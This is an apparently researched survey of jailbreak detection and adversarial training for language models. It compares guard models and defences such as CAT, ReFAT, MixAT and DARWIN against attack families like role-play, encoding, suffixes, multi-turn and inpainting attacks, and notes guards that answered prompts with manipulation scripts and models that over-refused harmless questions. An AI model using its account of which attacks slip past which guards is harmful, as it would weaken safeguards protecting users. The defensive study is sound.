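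Prompt Guard, which looks for attack techniques instead of harms, has only 86 million parameters. Wang and colleagues tested both products on nine kinds of attack. They also tested WildGuard, whose training data also included harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, and GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The table shows the share of attack prompts that each model flagged for seven of the nine kinds of attack when given only the prompt.

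| Attack | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks from the web | 44% | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Machine-made variations on human templates | 32% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Optimized suffixes | 61% | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Requests reworded by another model | 54% | 6% | 94% | 93% |
| Requests split into innocent-looking parts | 16% | 6% | 50% | 64% |
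| Requests in Bengali | 5% | 0% | 20% | 65% |
| Gradual attacks over several messages | 3% | 0.5% | 24% | 26% |

Prompt Guard caught every human-written jailbreak but almost none of the reworded requests, which lack the usual marks of a jailbreak. Llama Guard caught about half of the reworded requests, presumably because the harmful subject was still visible. But it missed more than half of the human-written jailbreaks, so learning categories of harm did not ensure that it could find harm inside a long role-play script.

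### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

The largest reported loss on new attacks is in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025). Young tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Many of the new prompts present the request as part of the user's job. In one, the user claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get into the vendor database. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost 6.5 points, which Young interprets as the best generalization of the ten.

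These accuracy figures count harmless prompts correctly passed as well as attacks caught, and the share of harmless prompts differs greatly between the two sets. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. The score of a guard that never flagged anything would therefore fall from 38% on the public set to 7% on the new one. The detection rates below, calculated from Young's totals, avoid this problem. They are ranges because they depend on how each guard did on the ten harmless new prompts.

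| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

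LlamaGuard caught only about a fifth of the attacks in each set, so little of its 26-point loss came from catching fewer attacks. The three strongest guards did get much worse, and Qwen3Guard lost more than 50 points.

The smaller Granite model caught about half of the attacks in both sets and wrongly blocked 26% of the harmless prompts, so its small gap is little reason to choose it. Many of its errors came from failing to give a verdict. A system that blocked every prompt the model didn't clearly label "safe" would have stopped 87.5% of the harmful prompts, along with 34% of the harmless ones. In about 11% of its responses, the model answered the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in about 14% of its responses, and its answers included scripts for manipulating people and finished disinformation articles.

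Young suspects that the leading guards had trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the gap can't prove it. The suspicion is reasonable, because developers do train on public collections. Ming and colleagues, for instance, say that Sangfor added samples from public safety benchmarks to its guard's training data.

But the new prompts are also harder and more ambiguous. One of Young's examples is a question any security trainer might ask, about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering. Agreement among the people who labelled the new prompts was high, at 0.89, but that question alone gives a guard little basis for blocking it. The ten guards had an average error rate of 97% on the 28 prompts with a business framing. The study has no new prompts in the blunt style of the public ones, which would help separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

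The sample is large enough to rule out chance as the explanation for Qwen3Guard's loss. It is too small to rank the best guards on new prompts, because the top three scored 51.0%, 49.7% and 46.9%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Young also notes that the new prompts may favour styles of attack that their writers expected to work.

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller drop in detection on unfamiliar attacks. The study fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on all types of jailbreak but one and tested it on the missing type. BERT caught between 92% and 100% of the unfamiliar jailbreaks, depending on the type, compared with 98.3% when the training and test sets contained the same types.

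However, three of the five held-out types resembled one another. They told the model to act as a superior model, to enter an administrator mode or to simulate being jailbroken, so when one was held out, the other two were still in the training data. The type least like the others, an appeal to ethics, had the lowest detection rate. Hawkins and colleagues also sorted most of the jailbreaks into types using classifiers that were little more than 80% accurate, so some examples of each held-out type must have remained in the training data, which probably made detection easier. Their results are compatible with Young's if the loss in performance depends mainly on how much an attack differs from the training data.

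The same caution applies to high scores for newer guards. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a guard trained continually on jailbreaks from a program that keeps developing new attack strategies. The guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks, more than any guard it was compared with. However, that average doesn't measure how well it would catch a family of attacks that the program never discovers.

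### General language models as detectors

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) argue that general ability matters more than specialized training. They compared six general models with specialized detectors on plain requests and jailbreaks. The general models received a short instruction to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one.

GPT-4 caught about 87% of the harmful prompts of each kind, with a false positive rate of 1.5% on plain harmless prompts. Prompt Guard caught 54.5% of the jailbreaks but only 4.9% of the plain harmful requests. For LLM Guard, a detector from the company Protect AI, the figures were 79.9% and 0.2%. (The paper's main table appears to have the headings for jailbreaks and plain requests swapped, since its breakdown by type of harm, which covers only plain requests, matches the other column.)

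The detectors' failure on plain requests mostly shows that they do a different job. More relevant to new families is their performance on encoded or reversed text, where several of them failed almost completely. Mariaccia and colleagues combine the results in a single score,

score = ¼ D_jailbreak + ¼ D_plain + ½ (1 − FPR),

where the two *D* terms are detection rates and FPR is the false positive rate. A detector that never flagged anything would get 0.5, so Prompt Guard's 0.646 is not far above doing nothing. GPT-4 got 0.926, though it had an advantage because the researchers had used it for the first round of labelling.

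Models sometimes answered prompts that they classified as harmful in a separate query. Mistral Large answered more than half of the prompts it classified this way. A developer can therefore get some protection by having the same model classify each prompt before answering it.

By 2026 the best guard models had caught up with general models at detecting plain harmful requests. Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems, including general models released between mid-2025 and March 2026. Qwen3Guard-8B detected 94.9% of plain harmful requests with no false positives, while gpt-oss-120b, the best general model, detected 93.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, but Qwen3Guard was almost four times as fast.

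The researchers applied 13 jailbreak techniques to the same kinds of request. The table gives detection rates for some of these techniques and includes Prompt Guard 2 as an example of a dedicated jailbreak detector.

| Technique | Prompt Guard 2 | Median of 5 dedicated detectors | Median of 14 general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play and other psychological framing | 69% | 71% | 86% |
| Encoding | 0% | 55% | 91% |
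| Languages with little training data | 1% | 17% | 80% |
| Harmful question after several harmless ones | 2% | 6% | 92% |
| Text drawn as ASCII art | 0% | 43% | 10% |

Prompt Guard 2 caught 93% of the jailbreaks in a public collection from 2022 and 2023, but only about 18% of this new set. General models did far better on nearly every technique and were better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones presented with the same technique. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 62% of the harmless requests that used psychological framing, while the median general model flagged 17%. Part of this difference arises because Prompt Guard 2 is meant to flag any jailbreak, even when the underlying request is harmless.

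This is good evidence that general models handle unfamiliar wrappings better than detectors trained on the form of attacks. It doesn't show how general models compare with guard models trained on harm, because Waibl and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard and similar models only on plain requests. Wang and colleagues tested such guards on jailbreaks, and the guards' weak results on Bengali and split requests suggest that they do lag behind general models, but those guards are older.

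More capable general models do not reliably catch more attacks either. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of jailbreaks across four datasets, while the newer GPT-5.4 caught 86.4%. The false positive rate on harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers also fell, from 15.9% to 12.5%. In five of six comparisons between an older or smaller model and a newer or larger one, the newer or larger model had fewer false positives. Each model answered only yes or no, so the newer ones may simply have a higher threshold for calling something harmful.

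Nearly all the systems failed against attacks that used ASCII art. Two dedicated detectors caught most of these attacks, but they also flagged nearly all the harmless ASCII art. The researchers did not check whether any chatbot could read and answer the attack prompts, so some of the misses may not matter.

Specialized models still did better than general ones against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model processes. PIGuard, a dedicated detector, caught 92% of these attacks with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while the best general model caught 69%. But the general models had been told to look for harmful requests, and an injected instruction doesn't have to ask for anything harmful.

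### Written policies and step-by-step reasoning

Waibl and colleagues also tested whether a written policy helps general models. They tried three instructions on 1,400 plain prompts: a one-line question, a longer instruction to act as a moderator, and that longer instruction plus a list of 11 kinds of harm.

| Accuracy | One-line question | Longer instruction | With list of harms |
|---|---|---|---|
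| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |

Three of the four models were less accurate with the list of harms than with the one-line question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 10 points, but it gained as much from the longer instruction alone. The test used clear-cut requests without jailbreaks, where a policy helps least, so it gives little evidence of how a policy would help with a new family of attacks.

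The evidence for reasoning is more encouraging. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GuardReasoner and WildGuard performed about equally well on familiar attacks, but GuardReasoner caught 65% of the Bengali requests against WildGuard's 20%, and 64% of the split requests against 50%. Reasoning about what a prompt asks for would plausibly help most when the request is disguised. However, the two guards differ in more than reasoning, and GuardReasoner may simply be better at Bengali. It was also among the slowest guards tested and used the most memory. Waibl and colleagues turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting for their general models, so their comparison doesn't show how much reasoning would help.

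### Reading the response

A guard that reads the response should be less affected by the type of attack, because a successful jailbreak produces harmful output however the request was disguised. Some models also detect harm much more often when they can see the response. On plain requests covering the same ten kinds of harm, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 65% of the prompts but 92% of the exchanges that included a harmful response.

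The benefit against jailbreaks was smaller. Wang and colleagues measured how often attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded when the same guard read only the prompt and when it also read the response.

| Attack success rate | No guard | GuardReasoner, prompt only | GuardReasoner, with response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-made variations on human templates | 49% | 1% | 5% |
| Optimized suffixes | 13% | 0% | 4% |
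| Requests split into innocent-looking parts | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| Gradual attacks over several messages | 23% | 14% | 11% |
| Average of all nine attacks | 24% | 14% | 14% |

Reading the response as well as the prompt improved detection of disguised attacks but slightly worsened detection of attacks that are obvious from the prompt. Most rows are based on only 100 requests, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. The reduction in false alarms was clearer. WildGuard's false positive rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous fell from more than 10% to less than 5% when it also read the response.

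GuardReasoner did not reduce the success rate of X-Teaming, an attack in which a group of cooperating models plans a conversation and revises it when the target refuses. X-Teaming succeeded on 91% of requests with no guard, 92% when GuardReasoner read the prompt and 95% when it also read the response. Of the 13 guard configurations that Wang and colleagues tested, the most effective against X-Teaming was Gradient Cuff, which examines the protected model's gradients, but 64% of the attacks still succeeded.

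## Adversarial training and attacks outside its training set, 2017 to 2026

Most guard models learn from a fixed collection of attacks. In adversarial training, a program generates attacks against the model while it is learning, and the model trains on the ones that do the most damage. The improved spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues was an early version of the same idea. (The domain adversarial training that Markov and colleagues used is a different technique.)

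### The min-max objective

Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in 2017:

min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S(x)} L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ].

Here *x* is an input with the correct label *y*, *f_θ* is a model with parameters θ, *δ* is a change to the input and *L* is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is. *S(x)* is the set of changes the attacker may make. For an image, it might contain every change that alters each pixel by at most a small amount. The inner step searches *S(x)* for the change that causes the largest loss. The outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce the average (E) of that loss over the training examples.

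The training objective includes only changes in *S(x)*. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen adversary as one whose set *T(x)* contains all of *S(x)* and more. The worst loss over *T(x)* is at least as large as the worst loss over *S(x)*, but training aims to reduce only the second. Suppose *S(x)* contains two disguises for a harmful request, with losses of 0.1 and 0.3, and *T(x)* adds a third with a loss of 4. Training aims to reduce the 0.3. It may also reduce the 4 if the third disguise affects the model in much the same way, but the objective doesn't require that.

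A second problem is that adversarial training averages the loss over only the requests in its training data. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that adversarially trained models can refuse an elaborate optimized attack and still answer the same request when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language.

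### Unforeseen attacks on image classifiers

Researchers first met this problem with images. Most defences were trained against changes that were small by one mathematical measure, such as the largest change to any pixel. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a set of tests from attacks that the defences had not been trained on, including four new ones. The defences gave little protection against these attacks, so good results on the usual test were weak evidence of general robustness.

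One response is to enlarge *S(x)*. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, generated several types of change for each image and trained on the strongest. This takes a lot of computation, since every image needs an attack of every type. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) describes training on a single type as overfitting to it. Its method reduces the computation by covering the types over the course of training instead of all at once. Both methods need a list of types in advance. That requirement is reasonable for small changes to pixels, but nobody has such a list for the ways to phrase a request.

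### From optimized suffixes to perturbed embeddings

A language model produces text instead of a label, so its adversarial training usually aims to make it more likely to refuse the attacked request, less likely to give the harmful answer, and no worse at answering ordinary questions. R2D2, the first such method to work against a variety of attacks, generated GCG suffixes during training. Finding one suffix took about 2,570 passes through the model.

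Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, reduced this to 20 passes with a method called CAT. A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. CAT adds a small change to each embedding instead of changing the text. It adjusts these changes over ten steps to make the harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to refuse anyway. The changed embeddings generally don't match real words, so users generally couldn't type the attacks used in training.

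All the text attacks in the evaluation were therefore new to the model. The table shows their success rates before and after CAT. In PAIR (last column), a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target model's answers.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (2B) | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
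| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |

Robustness to perturbed embeddings also protected the models well against GCG and AutoDAN, but it gave two of the three little or no protection against PAIR. A variant of CAT that uses a loss from preference training cut PAIR's success rate on Mistral-7B to 7.5%, but that model then answered only 64% of a set of harmless questions worded like the harmful ones.

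The wording mattered because nearly all the training requests were blunt commands, so the R2D2 model had partly learned to refuse that sentence pattern. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused a command to tell a story but answered a polite question about how to build a bomb.

### Removing the refusal feature

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, looked for something that different attacks have in common. Earlier research had found that a language model's decision to refuse depends largely on one direction in its internal activations, the refusal feature. At each layer it is

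*r* = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts).

Yu and colleagues found that GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks all tend to shift a model's activations on harmful requests toward its activations on harmless ones. Resetting the feature that separates the two to its normal value for harmful requests stopped the attacks from working.

Their training method, ReFAT, imitates this shared effect directly. For a share of the harmful prompts, it removes the part of each activation *h* that lies along the refusal feature,

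*h′* = *h* − *r̂*(*r̂* · *h*),

where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1. The model must then learn to refuse using whatever other evidence of harm remains. Because training changes the activations, ReFAT recalculates *r* every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts.

The table shows attack success rates on Mistral-7B. The middle column gives the rates for a control model, which was trained to refuse the same requests with its activations left intact.

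| Attack | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusal feature (used in training) | 86% | 70% | 21% |
| GCG | 64% | 58% | 17% |
| PAIR | 70% | 43% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 77% | 50% | 29% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 73% | 15% | 7% |

ReFAT didn't train on any of the four text attacks, but it made them about as weak as the attack it did train on. Removing the refusal feature during training accounts for nearly all the improvement against GCG and about half the improvement against PAIR and AutoDAN. Ordinary refusal training accounts for most of the improvement against human-written jailbreaks.

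This is some of the better evidence that adversarial training can generalize across families of attack. The reason is fairly clearly that these families work through the same internal mechanism, so attacks that avoid the mechanism should still succeed. Some of the GCG prompts that beat a ReFAT model made it switch to Italian or slangy English, which is very different from the plain English prompts Yu and colleagues used to calculate the refusal feature.

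### MixAT and the any-attack measure

*MIXAT* (2025) introduced a method, MixAT, that combines text attacks with CAT's perturbed embeddings. A language model first rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the method then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten text. In symbols, the training set of attacks is

*S(x)* = { *x′* + *δ* : *x′* ∈ *R(x)*, ‖*δ*‖ ≤ ε },

where *R(x)* contains the rewritten versions of *x* and ε limits the size of the perturbation. About half of the training batches use rewritten requests, and the rest use plain ones.

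The paper also proposed a stricter measure, which counts the defence as failing on a request if any of the tested attacks succeeds. If six attacks each work on a different 10% of requests, the average success rate is 10%, but the any-attack rate is 60%. An attacker who can try several methods will succeed at a rate much closer to 60%.

The table gives results for Zephyr-7B. "Trained" marks the attack types used in a defence's training, and the last column is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the model answered.

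| Training attacks | Persuasion | PAIR | GCG | Human-written | Any attack | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 65% | 7.5% | 0% (trained) | 45% | 77.5% | 34% |
| Perturbed embeddings (CAT) | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 5% | 70% | 51% |
| Persuasion only | 2.5% (trained) | 15% | 55% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94% |
| MixAT | 0% (trained) | 0% | 12.5% | 5% | 15% | 74% |
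| MixAT with suffixes | 0% (trained) | 5% | 2.5% (trained) | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56% |

R2D2 and persuasion-only training each nearly eliminated the attack used in their own training but failed more than half the time against the attack used to train the other, so both had the same any-attack rate. MixAT did far better than either, including on attacks it had not seen. It was weakest against GCG until the researchers added suffixes to the training, which made training about eight times as long and led the model to refuse more harmless questions.

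The paper summarizes its result as an any-attack rate below 20%, against more than 50% for earlier defences. This holds for three of the four models in its main comparison. The exception is Llama 3 8B, where the rate was 25% for MixAT and 40% for a released model with an earlier defence, latent adversarial training. The tests used only 40 requests, so 15% means attacks succeeded on six, and the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 29%. Even 29% would be a large improvement on 70%.

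Generating the attacks during training was important. When the researchers instead prepared them all in advance using the original model, the any-attack rate on Llama 3 rose from 25% to 52.5%. Attacks on the original model presumably stop being the worst case once the model starts to change.

### One more attack

A year later, Hu and colleagues tested CAT and MixAT with an attack neither had trained on. The attack, called inpainting, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given the beginning of a harmful answer, the model writes prompts that would naturally lead to that answer. Hu and colleagues also built a defence, DAT, which trains on inpainted prompts and perturbs their embeddings as CAT does. These are the success rates on Llama 3 8B, using 100 requests.

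| Training attacks | GCG | PAIR | Repeated random edits | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Perturbed embeddings (CAT) | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT with suffixes | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Inpainted prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% (trained) | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% (trained) | 36% |

Without the inpainting attack, MixAT's any-attack rate would have been at most 10%, the sum of the success rates for the other attacks, including direct requests. That one new attack raised it to 77%. The result on Qwen2.5-14B was almost the same, at 75%. Even the any-attack rate covers only the attacks that researchers thought to include.

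DAT is clearly the strongest of these defences, but the low success rate of inpainting attacks against it doesn't show that it generalizes to new families of attack, because it trained on prompts from the same generator. The model trained on inpainted prompts alone also resisted inpainting well, but repeated random edits succeeded against it 88% of the time.

Hu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect more from DAT. They prove that the true expected worst loss differs from the one DAT trains on by at most 2*B*ε, where *B* is the largest possible loss and ε is the average distance between the generator's prompts and the real prompts that lead to harmful answers. If attackers move to prompts that the generator rarely writes, ε is large and the bound guarantees very little.

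### Short suffixes against long ones

The most precise result about generalization concerns a single family of attacks, adversarial suffixes. Longer suffixes are stronger but take longer to generate during training. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training on suffixes of order √*M* in length is enough to defend against suffixes of order *M*.

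They prove this for a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems, where the attacker alters the last few examples in the input. The part of the error bound that depends on the attack's length grows with

M_test² / M_train⁴,

where M_train and M_test are the numbers of altered examples in training and in the attack. With 10 in training and 100 in the attack, the ratio is 10,000 / 10,000, or 1. With 20 and 400 it is again 1, so training attacks need to double in length only when the real ones quadruple.

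Fu and colleagues then trained five language models on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. For GCG, success rates rose with √M_test / M_train on all five models, as the theory suggests. Training on 20-token suffixes cut success by at least 30%, even for attacks with 120-token suffixes. With two other suffix-search methods, the relationship appeared on only some of the models.

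The theorem compares attacks that differ only in length, so it describes generalization to variants. The table gives success rates on Vicuna-7B for two attacks without suffixes, which show how much further the protection extends. DeepInception prompts the model to imagine scenes nested within other scenes.

| Suffix length in training | None | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
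| PAIR | 84% | 53% | 48% | 42% | 50% | 44% | 55% |
| DeepInception | 76% | 39% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DeepInception stopped working once the training suffixes reached 20 tokens. Training on the shortest suffixes cut PAIR's success by about a third, and longer suffixes did not consistently reduce it further. The theory does not predict which unfamiliar attacks suffix training will stop completely and which it will only weaken.

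### Simulated jailbreaks and evolving attackers

A defence can also be trained without example attacks, so that it doesn't depend on an incomplete list of them. *Steering Beyond the Support*, a 2026 paper, takes activations from harmful requests that the model refuses and searches for directions in which they could move, without using any jailbreak prompts or labels. Pushing the activations along these directions simulates the states that a successful jailbreak might produce. The method then trains a small steering mechanism to move those states back towards refusal while leaving the activations for harmless requests unchanged. The two steps alternate, as in the min-max objective.

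The researchers tested three language models against six well-known jailbreak families that were new to the defence, and attack success rates were mostly below 5%. Like ReFAT's results, this supports the idea that many jailbreaks lead to similar internal states, and the paper reports that the simulated states covered more of the real ones as training progressed. But well-known families also had low success rates against MixAT before the inpainting test, so results on classical attacks are weak evidence of how a defence will perform against a new one.

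Another option is to train the attacker as well. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other. They first used GPT-4o to extract attack ideas from many research papers. After one round of training, the attacker succeeded 73% of the time against a model with an earlier defence. By the end of training, it succeeded 7% of the time against the defending model.

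That 7% is the success rate of the attacker the defender was trained against. *DARWIN* tested the released defender against a different evolving attacker, which succeeded more than 92% of the time. This second attacker chains strategies, choosing each one according to what has failed, and it may be much stronger. Still, the difference is a good reason to test an adversarially trained system with an attacker that wasn't used in its training.

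### Training the guard itself

All these experiments adversarially trained the model that answers requests, and most used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The min-max objective applies equally well to a separate classifier, with the classification error as the loss, and embedding perturbations should work on classifiers that are language models. ReFAT applies less directly because a classifier labels requests instead of refusing them, though the classifier may have a similar internal direction for harm. The attack success rates from these experiments do not apply to classifiers, because an attack can fool a classifier without producing a harmful answer.

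For a safety classifier, over-refusal means false positives, and a classifier that rejected as many harmless questions as the R2D2 model did would be useless in a deployed service.

DARWIN is the clearest example of adversarial training for a guard. Vidgen and colleagues had earlier done something similar for hate speech with human annotators, and DARWIN automates the process. It starts from Qwen3Guard-8B and trains it for 20 rounds. In each round, the attacker disguises a prompt in up to 20 ways and stops when the guard gets the label wrong. The guard then minimizes

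*L* = E[ CE(*G(x̃)*, *y*) ] + E[ CE(*G(x)*, *y*) ],

where *x* is the plain prompt, *x̃* is the disguised one, *y* is the correct label, *G* is the guard and CE is the ordinary classification error. Another language model discards disguises that change what the prompt asks for.

In each round, the attacker disguises 25 harmful prompts and 225 harmless ones, so the guard can't do well by flagging every strange format. When the researchers left the harmless prompts undisguised, the guard allowed only 59% of sensitive but harmless requests, down from 80%.

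To test generalization, the researchers kept whole attack families out of training, grouping them by mechanism rather than wording. They applied 30 strategies from these families to 100 harmful requests that were also absent from training, and measured how often the guard labelled the result safe. The table compares guards at the end of training, when the full method's attacker had 200 strategies.

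| Guard | Success of held-out families |
|---|---|
| Early version, when the attacker had 50 strategies | 54% |
| Fixed set of 50 strategies throughout | 49% |
| New strategies, but no feedback from the current guard | 38% |
| New strategies and feedback | 26% |

Adversarial training halved the success rate of attacks from unfamiliar families, but the guard still missed a quarter of them, so it needs other defences behind it. More training against the same 50 strategies left the guard at 49%, little better than the early version, so most of the improvement must have come from adding new strategies and aiming them at the guard's current weaknesses.

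## Diversity of training attacks, 2024 to 2026

DARWIN's results suggest that training on many kinds of attack should help a defence handle new kinds, even without an attacker in the training loop. But researchers use "diversity" for three properties of a training set, and only one has much to do with how well a defence handles new families of attack.

### Examples, topics and methods

A training set can have more examples, more harmful topics or more attack methods. Suppose a developer makes 10,000 jailbreaks by wrapping each of 5,000 harmful requests in two role-play scripts. Wrapping another 5,000 requests on the same topics in the same scripts doubles the number of examples. If the added requests instead cover new topics, such as gambling, the set also gains topics. It gains methods only if the developer disguises the requests in new ways, such as encoding them or splitting them into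 parts.

Adding more examples and topics leaves the set of exploits, *e* in the notation *e* ‖ *p*, unchanged. The classifier learns more precisely what role-play attacks look like and what kinds of harm people ask for, but gets no practice at detecting encoded requests. The detector of Piet and colleagues had this limitation and missed most suffix attacks despite training on many different requests.

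Training on more attack methods helps because it changes which rule fits the training data most easily. If every attack uses role-play, a classifier can fit the data just by detecting role-play. If the attacks use twenty methods with little in common except a harmful request, recognizing the request is a simpler rule than recognizing each method. A large model can still learn a separate rule for each method and then miss a new one. Including harmless prompts that use the same methods discourages this, as it did in DARWIN's training.

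### WildTeaming and its training set

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) collected attack methods from ordinary users. The researchers took 16,854 harmful prompts from two public records of chatbot conversations, keeping only prompts that also got a harmful response from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched all the prompts for these tactics and for new ones, such as opening with a content warning. It found 105,438 instances, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 distinct tactics.

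A language model makes new attacks by rewriting a plain harmful request using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 prompts with responses, and includes both harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and disguised forms.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions plus different parts of this dataset. The first three columns of figures show attack success rates, and the last shows the share of harmless disguised prompts the model refused.

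| Safety data | Plain requests | Human-written jailbreaks | WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Disguised, harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

The plain and disguised sets were apparently the same size, about 100,000 prompts each, and the disguised requests were rewritten versions of plain ones. The large difference on human-written jailbreaks therefore comes mainly from the tactics used to disguise the requests. It doesn't show generalization to a new family of attacks, because those tactics came from users who were probably writing or copying jailbreaks similar to the human-written ones.

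The model trained only on disguised harmful requests refused more than half of the harmless disguised prompts but still answered 44% of the human-written jailbreaks. It had probably learned to recognize the style of WildJailbreak's attacks. Adding harmless prompts in the same style cut the 44% figure to 16%, but it also doubled the amount of safety data.

These experiments varied the type and amount of data, not the number of tactics. As few as 2,000 safety examples clearly improved the results, but the researchers needed up to 60,000 to get satisfactory responses more than 95% of the time.

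*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) trained an attacking model to produce many different successful prompts. Models trained to refuse those prompts also resisted prompts from other attacking models, though all of these attackers used reinforcement learning.

### Reconstructing new jailbreaks from old skills

Training data may not need to cover every future attack if attackers mostly reuse old ideas. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new jailbreaks largely recombine skills from earlier ones. They studied attacks from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024.

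An automated pipeline extracted 16,901 skills that turn a plain harmful request into a jailbreak. Many were versions of the same idea. One skill, giving the request an academic pretext, appears both in PAP, a set of persuasion techniques, and in AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that searches for attack strategies.

Dabas and colleagues compressed these skills with sparse dictionary learning. In its standard form, this method represents each item as a list of numbers *xᵢ* and looks for a smaller set of building blocks, or primitives, that can be added together to approximate every item. It minimizes

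Σᵢ ‖*xᵢ* − *D aᵢ*‖² + λ Σᵢ ‖*aᵢ*‖₁,

where the columns of *D* are the primitives and *aᵢ* says how much of each primitive goes into item *i*. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes large weights and so pushes most of them to zero, which leaves each item as a mixture of only a few primitives.

Suppose a dictionary has two primitives, (1, 0, 0) for an academic pretext and (0, 1, 0) for a request for code. A new skill at (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) is close to 0.8 of the first plus 0.5 of the second, with a squared error of 0.01. A skill at (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) has a squared error of at least 0.81 for any combination of the two, so the dictionary can represent only a small part of it.

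The real dictionary has about 397 primitives, with readable descriptions written by language models. To test it on new attacks, the researchers built it only from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and used it to reconstruct the skills in later ones. According to the *Adversarial Déjà Vu* project page, reconstructing an unseen skill took about five to seven primitives on average. As the dictionary covered more attacks, its score for explaining unseen skills rose and then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4 on the paper's own scale. Dabas and colleagues interpret the plateau as a sign that new attacks are becoming less novel.

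### Training on combinations of skills

Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT) is a defence based on this idea. It applies several primitives to a harmful request and trains the model on the result, rather than on complete published attacks. One example combines a request for executable code with a narrative that appeals to authority. WildTeaming mixes tactics in a similar way, but it uses thousands of tactics from users' prompts, while ASCoT takes its primitives from a compressed dictionary of published attacks.

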